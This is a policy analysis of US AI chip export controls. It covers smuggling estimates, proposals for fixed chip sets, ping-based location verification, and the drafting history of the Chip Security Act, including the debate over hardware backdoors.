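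Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls rest on the outdated idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers evade the controls, developers learn to do more with less computing, and small models that spread widely may matter more than the largest ones. The paper proposes combining the controls with training limits and checks on who uses leading models through the cloud. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called the controls a failure, saying they encourage Chinese competitors, though he has an interest in selling more chips.

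These criticisms show that the controls can't stop China from building advanced AI, but the controls may still delay it, and Chatham House accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing. Whether the delay is worth the harm depends on what the United States wants to use it for, which Tang and Tran say is still unclear. The United States wouldn't sell China a million H200s if it were trying to hold China's abilities at a fixed level, and it wouldn't ban Blackwells if it were trying to keep China dependent on American chips. The revenue share and the tariff make its goal even less clear, because they give it a financial reason to approve sales.

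The controls are a poor answer to the danger that Scher and colleagues fear, because they don't restrict American developers at all. They might give the United States time to be more careful, but only if it chooses to use its lead that way. They also encourage China to build a supply chain that no foreign government can control. Such a supply chain would make new chips harder to track if the two countries later wanted to agree on limits, because production would no longer be concentrated in a few allied countries.

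The controls are still quite narrow compared with a ban on all trade, since phones, ordinary computers and most gaming cards remain legal to export. But a Chinese hospital that wants fast chips to run a medical model faces much the same rule as a company training the most advanced models, because a limit on a chip's speed applies regardless of how the chip is used.

### Selling fast chips in fixed sets

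A narrower rule would limit how many chips can work together without reducing the speed of each chip. The 2022 rule did a rough version of this by restricting exports for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined by their total speed within a given space. By one of its measures, about 3,000 H100s in about 1,200 cubic metres would count as a supercomputer. But the restriction depended on the seller knowing what the buyer was building.

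In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND suggested building the limit into the chip. Under their "fixed set" proposal, each chip would connect at full speed only to a predetermined group of other chips. The government could then exempt such chips from the export ban.

The manufacturer could do this by giving every chip in a set a shared secret key. Each chip would check for the key before opening a fast link, and would exchange data only slowly with any device that lacked it. The table shows how long a single set of H100s would take to train a model, using 8-bit numbers at 40 per cent of peak speed.

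| H100s in a set | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to repeat GPT-6 Astra's run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 years | 4,700 years |
| 64 | 7 months | 580 years |
| 256 | 8 weeks | 145 years |
| 1,024 | 2 weeks | 36 years |

A set of 64 chips could comfortably hold and run the largest public models, which would meet the hospital's needs. The H800, by contrast, had slower links for every user, even inside a single server, and DeepSeek could still connect 2,048 of them.

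It is hard to choose a speed limit for the outside connection, because a developer could give each set its own copy of the model, train the copies separately, and combine what they had learned only occasionally. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found, with small models, that eight groups of chips could train well while combining their results only once every 500 steps. Suppose a model has 200 billion weights, each training step takes 20 seconds, and each set has to send 400 gigabytes whenever the copies are combined. If the DeepMind result held for a model of this size, each set would need to send an average of only 40 megabytes per second.

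| Outside connection for the whole set | Time spent training, combining every step | Time spent training, combining every 500 steps | Time to load a 200-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 5% | 96% | 3 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 0.05% | 20% | 6 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 0.005% | 2% | 2 days |

A limit of one gigabyte per second would hardly slow a developer who used the newer method, though it looks very restrictive by the usual standards. A limit of one megabyte per second would work, and the set of chips could still serve several thousand people using a text chatbot. However, the set would be almost useless for video, and loading a new model would take two days. Better methods of distributed training would lower the safe speed further.

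Some kinds of training hardly need fast connections between chips. Developers increasingly improve a model by letting it attempt millions of tasks and rewarding the successful attempts. Separate sets of chips could make the attempts and send only text back to one set that updates the model. Restricting chips to fixed sets also doesn't limit how many AI agents someone runs, since each agent can work within its own set.

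Repairs are another problem, because chips fail often in large data centres. If only the manufacturer could add a replacement to a set, a Chinese owner would depend on an American company for every repair. The manufacturer could include spare chips in each set, but then the owner might run the spares too.

Even so, the terms might be easier to accept than most of the alternatives, because the buyer gets chips at full speed and doesn't have to report where they are or what they are doing. But China would have to believe that the lock did nothing else, and it might not, since its regulators suspected a backdoor in the H20. The terms would also require the United States to believe that Chinese engineers couldn't remove the lock, even though they could buy as many chips as they wanted to practise on.

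## Checking where exported chips are: the Chip Security Act

Even if an export rule stops Nvidia from shipping a chip to China, a buyer in Malaysia can still send it there. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may soon pass, would make American companies check that the AI chips they sell abroad haven't gone to China or another restricted country. The measure is very narrow, because honest customers could still use as many chips as they liked for any purpose.

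### How many chips reach China illegally

In May 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts the two statements.

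*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar median estimate of 466,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Many of the chips were newer than the H100, so Epoch counts the total as about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's AI compute. If they were all in one place, they could run nearly five 100-day training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's at the same time.

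Epoch reached its figure in two ways. The first starts from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have described, which involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch reduces the total, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that outsiders have detected a quarter of the smuggling, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

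A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on that guess. If half of the alleged 282,000 really arrived, and outsiders detected a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be

141,000 / 0.25 = 564,000

The total would be 1.4 million if the detection rate were 10 per cent and about 176,000 if it were 80 per cent. Epoch's full simulation gives similar results, with a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch based its guess partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

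The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling smuggled chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), which gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then averages the two methods, which narrows the published range. Both methods rely on guesses about what reporters and investigators miss, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

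The newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk and Epoch both drew on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, so the earlier estimate doesn't independently confirm Epoch's.

In the largest known case, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged several people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. They allege that the group sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. Epoch estimates that the servers held about 80,000 Nvidia chips. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. The charges are unproven. A much smaller case, against a company called Hao Global, ended in a plea deal that covered 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

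Smugglers have other routes too. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces how restricted chips probably reach Chinese users, including through purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It draws on Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data.

The way companies sell chips makes smuggling easier. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, where American police can't easily intervene.

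The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, relies on trade records, intelligence, tips and occasional visits. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the bureau has no idea which chips to investigate once they are overseas. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Smugglers can remove these devices if they find them, but a location-checking function inside the chip is harder to remove.

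### Locating a chip by timing its replies

A phone can find its position by GPS, but GPS suits AI chips badly. Buildings block the signal, and someone with about $200 of equipment can fake it, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.) It prefers a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Engineers call such a message a ping, so the method is known as ping-based location verification. It works roughly like this:

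1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and keeps a record of the matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A genuine signature shows that the key in that chip produced the reply, and the random number shows that nobody prepared it in advance.
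5. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance. With several landmarks, each one gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most

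5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres

from the server.

An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a landmark, but can't reliably show that it is in China. For example, Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore through fibre. A reply in 10 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out, but one in 30 milliseconds proves little, since the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Malaysia with a poor connection.

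Checking whether a chip is outside China is usually enough to catch smugglers. IAPS thinks this check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but it sees more unsolved problems in locating a chip that could be anywhere in the world.

### What blurs the measurement

Ping-based methods can locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the network and the calculation. Indirect cable routes, traffic detours, busy routers and the time the chip needs to sign its answer all add delay, which widens the area where the chip could be. An unsigned paper also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* draws on interviews with seven professors. It adds private networks and poor calibration to these problems but still describes the method as practical.

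The errors matter most near a border. Hanoi is about 130 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a server in the same city within 1.3 milliseconds to prove that it hadn't crossed the border. Even a small delay in the local network could make a compliant data centre fail the check.

The server's operator could draw a smaller circle by assuming typical internet speeds instead of the speed of light in fibre. If messages normally cover 100 kilometres per millisecond, a 10-millisecond round trip suggests a distance of 500 kilometres instead of 1,000. But a smuggler could then rent a faster, direct private line. A chip 900 kilometres away could respond in 9 milliseconds and appear only 450 kilometres away.

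Even the larger circle might not contain the chip, because radio signals, and light in the newest hollow fibres, travel about 50 per cent faster than light in ordinary glass. If someone could use them for the whole route, a 10-millisecond reply would prove only that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres.

Stealing a chip's secret key would be more effective. Smugglers could put the key on a cheap computer near the landmark, and that computer would answer pings in place of the chip in China. But they would have to do this for every chip, and IAPS thinks that combining pings with a central register of chips would make large-scale cheating impractical for most groups other than governments.

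The checks should be cheap. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Existing chips would probably need only a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

The checks also reveal little about the customer, because the server receives the chip's rough location but no information about the model or data on it. However, a smuggled chip keeps working even if it stops responding to the checks. Disabling it would take one of the stronger controls, such as a licence that expires. A failure to respond gives investigators a reason to look for the chip and block the buyer's next order, but by then the missing chips may already be in China.

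### Pings compared with inspections

In October 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a study of how well the United States could check the location of exported chips. As Feldgoise described it to Tavenner, they compared five kinds of method:

- inspectors visit the data centre
- the owner posts chips to an inspector
- the owner shows the chips to an inspector by video
- software keeps an inventory of the owner's chips
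- the chip's position is worked out by GPS, from nearby networks or with pings

The three researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and pings met all four criteria. All the others were too easy to cheat, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. The researchers recommend that the Bureau of Industry and Security let companies use any method that meets all four.

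They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips visits and pings would find per dollar. Visits didn't find more than pings in any scenario.

An example with invented numbers shows why pings work so well. Suppose American companies have sold chips to 1,000 foreign sites, 50 of which have secretly passed theirs on to China, and each site visit costs $10,000. Visiting 100 sites at random would cost $1 million and catch about five of the 50.

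Now suppose the companies ping every site, half of the cheating sites fool the system, and 5 per cent of the honest ones fail the check because of bad connections. The system would flag 25 cheating sites and about 48 honest ones. Visiting all 73 would cost $730,000 and catch the 25 cheating sites. Even with $1 million added for the ping system, this would catch about three times as many cheating sites per dollar as random visits.

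Pings and visits therefore work best together. Feldgoise and his colleagues also see visits as a useful supplement to pings, especially for following up on suspicious results.

They admit that pings have "serious limitations". The checks can produce leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading them, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The total amount of smuggling is also unknown. The simulations compare methods by chips found per dollar, so pings could find the most chips per dollar in every simulation and still miss most of the smuggling.

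### How the text changed

Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the Act in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version. The Act's requirements have loosened since then. The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) with the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
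|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Exported chips must have location verification | Exported chips must have some reliable check for illegal diversion, as far as practicable |
| Deadline | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| Methods | Any feasible way of verifying location | Choices include on-site audits, written attestations and pings |
| Duty to report | Licence holders must report credible information that a chip has moved, changed hands or suffered tampering | Companies must report when a check can't confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a restricted country |
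| Reporting rules due | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger checks due | One year | Two years |
| After the study | The Commerce Department must require the checks it finds appropriate, within two years | The department may require them, within two years |

The biggest change is that companies may no longer need to locate the chip electronically. A July 2025 redraft in the U.S. House of Representatives already listed on-site audits as an option. By the time the House published another draft in August (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), the main deadline had moved to one year.

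The committee's version of the reporting duty is stricter than the first bill's in one way. The first bill required an exporter to report only if it heard about a missing chip. The committee's version would also require a report after a failed check, once the company had had reasonable time to repair a fault.

In June 2026 Huizenga proposed adding the Act to the annual defence bill. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), loosens the requirements further. The department's final rule "may" include a duty to report failed checks, which the March version made mandatory. The department could set different checks for different regions and companies, and could waive them altogether if they burdened American competitiveness too much. Before a waiver, it would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification.

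The amendment would also allow attestations only from companies the department trusted, mainly American companies and their subsidiaries that keep continuous control of their chips. This seems sensible, since Microsoft can probably account for the chips in its own foreign data centres more easily than an inspector can. Accepting an attestation from an unknown reseller would be far less safe.

Several limits in the amendment protect the industry and ordinary customers. The amendment doesn't tell the department to require location checks that need physical changes to chips, or any checks on products that aren't meant for AI data centres. The rules would apply to a chip only when someone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. Chips inside the United States would be exempt, as would chips already abroad until they legally changed hands.

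If the Act became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the basic checks would be due by December 2027 and any stronger ones perhaps not until December 2030. Companies could move faster. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several checks they could introduce in about a year.

The Act would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would require 10 more staff and cost $12 million by 2031, about half a per cent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. The office doesn't estimate what exporters would spend on the checks, because it doesn't count the conditions of an export licence as a mandate on business.

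### The Act's place in the defence bill

The Super Micro charges came a week before the House committee considered the Act and made it more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, as Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reported. (Bloomberg Government described a voice vote.)

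In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the bill's supporters talked mainly about China's armed forces and winning the AI race. Huizenga also said the bill had benefited from industry feedback and technical help from the Trump administration. The White House had already supported location verification in its AI Action Plan, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

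On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the defence bill, officially the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The text combines the committee's draft of 16 June with the bill that the House passed on 22 July.

The text includes the Chip Security Act along with the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to take up the text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. Negotiators may have changed the Act's wording since Huizenga's amendment, so the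 final deadlines and reporting duties could differ from those above.

### What the industry and the supporters wanted

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia apparently took a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster also said that Nvidia never put this in writing. The company didn't respond to requests for comment.

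Foster wants the Act to pass, so his account isn't neutral, but it fits the technical research, which generally finds that country-level checks need only software or firmware. The association's complaint is more convincing as a warning about scale. Nobody has run such a system on millions of chips whose owners might want to cheat, and its operators would have to handle many ordinary faults.

The audit option addresses part of the industry's complaint. Some data centres, particularly government ones, aren't connected to the internet and couldn't answer pings. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, points out that audits would let these sites comply. It also says that companies would do the checking themselves, so the government wouldn't be tracking the chips directly.

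Supporters also argue that checks could allow more exports. If the bureau can't tell which buyers in a country are smuggling chips, its main choices are to restrict sales to the whole country or accept that some chips will be smuggled. Checks would let honest buyers prove where their chips are, so the bureau could restrict sales only to the others. The May 2025 bill said that such checks could lead to "streamlined and larger shipments" for America's partners, and IAPS makes a similar argument.

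This is a good reason for foreign customers to accept the checks, but neither the May 2025 bill nor the June 2026 amendment guarantees them anything in return. Both only call for the Commerce Department to recommend ways to make export rules more flexible. A Malaysian company could pass every check and still face the same restrictions.

John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that mandatory tracking could backfire if the aim was to keep America ahead in AI. Foreign buyers who dislike American checks might choose Huawei's chips, even if those were slower. In the same report, Feldgoise thought built-in tracking could effectively deter smugglers.

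Both could be right, because the checks burden every foreign buyer and most buyers aren't smugglers. The burden is small if the checks are occasional messages that reveal a rough location. Frequent audits, or repeated false alarms that delayed a company's orders, would be much harder to accept.

### Is a location check a backdoor?

On 31 July 2025, less than three months after Huizenga introduced the Act, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors and soon published a statement with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

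A ping doesn't give anyone access to the chip, so the server can't use it to read a model or turn off the hardware. IAPS says a ping-based system would let owners prove roughly where their chips were without invasive monitoring. The seller often knows the approximate location already, because someone had to deliver the chips.

But China had some reason to be suspicious. The May 2025 bill told the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them. Buyers would also have to trust that the firmware that answered pings did nothing else, when it was installed and after every update. Even Chinese companies that bought H200s legally would face this problem, because the Act covers licensed exports.

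The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The wording of Huizenga's June amendment is weaker. It says that nothing in the section directs the department to require kill switches or geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area. But it doesn't clearly forbid the department from requiring them under its other powers, which the amendment expressly leaves unchanged.

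An outright ban on remote shut-off would have made the checks easier for foreign buyers to accept. Officials would have given up little, since the Act's main purpose is to find diverted chips, and a ping can do that without being able to disable them. Independent experts could also examine the firmware and publish their findings. China might still object, because the United States would be using the checks to enforce rules that China opposes.

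### Is the Act too weak?

Some people think the Act already concedes too much. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) objects that the March version calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the point is a good one, because with enough warning, a data centre that had sold its chips could borrow others or put something similar in their place.

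The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly set out dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. A dummy server might fool an inspector in a hurry, but it can't answer a ping by signing a random number with a real chip's key. Surprise visits and pings would both be more likely than a scheduled audit to catch this trick.

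Rehman also wants the Commerce Department to act well before its deadlines. The Act sets only the latest dates, so the department could do this without an amendment. Acting early would mean fewer chips are shipped without a check, after which nobody can easily trace them, but it would also leave less time to test the system and fix false alarms.

Another critic, in Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage*, doubts that real-time tracking is feasible on a large scale and argues that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. A chip in Singapore might run ordinary services for an American company, or it might train a model for an intermediary with links to China. The second point is right about rented chips, since a Chinese company can use them without moving them. The objection to real-time tracking applies less well to the Act, under which an occasional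 reply from the right country would be enough.

The Act could help AI safety mainly through a record of where chips are. The March version would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of each exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that the department should be required to do so, because governments could later use the record to verify compliance with a treaty on AI. The Act wouldn't prevent anybody from training a dangerous model in a permitted country.

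Such a record would be a useful start, since investigators looking for hidden data centres would have fewer missing chips to account for. But Huizenga's amendment exempts chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is, and American export rules give the department no way to track the chips that Huawei makes and sells within China. A treaty would need both countries to declare those chips as well.
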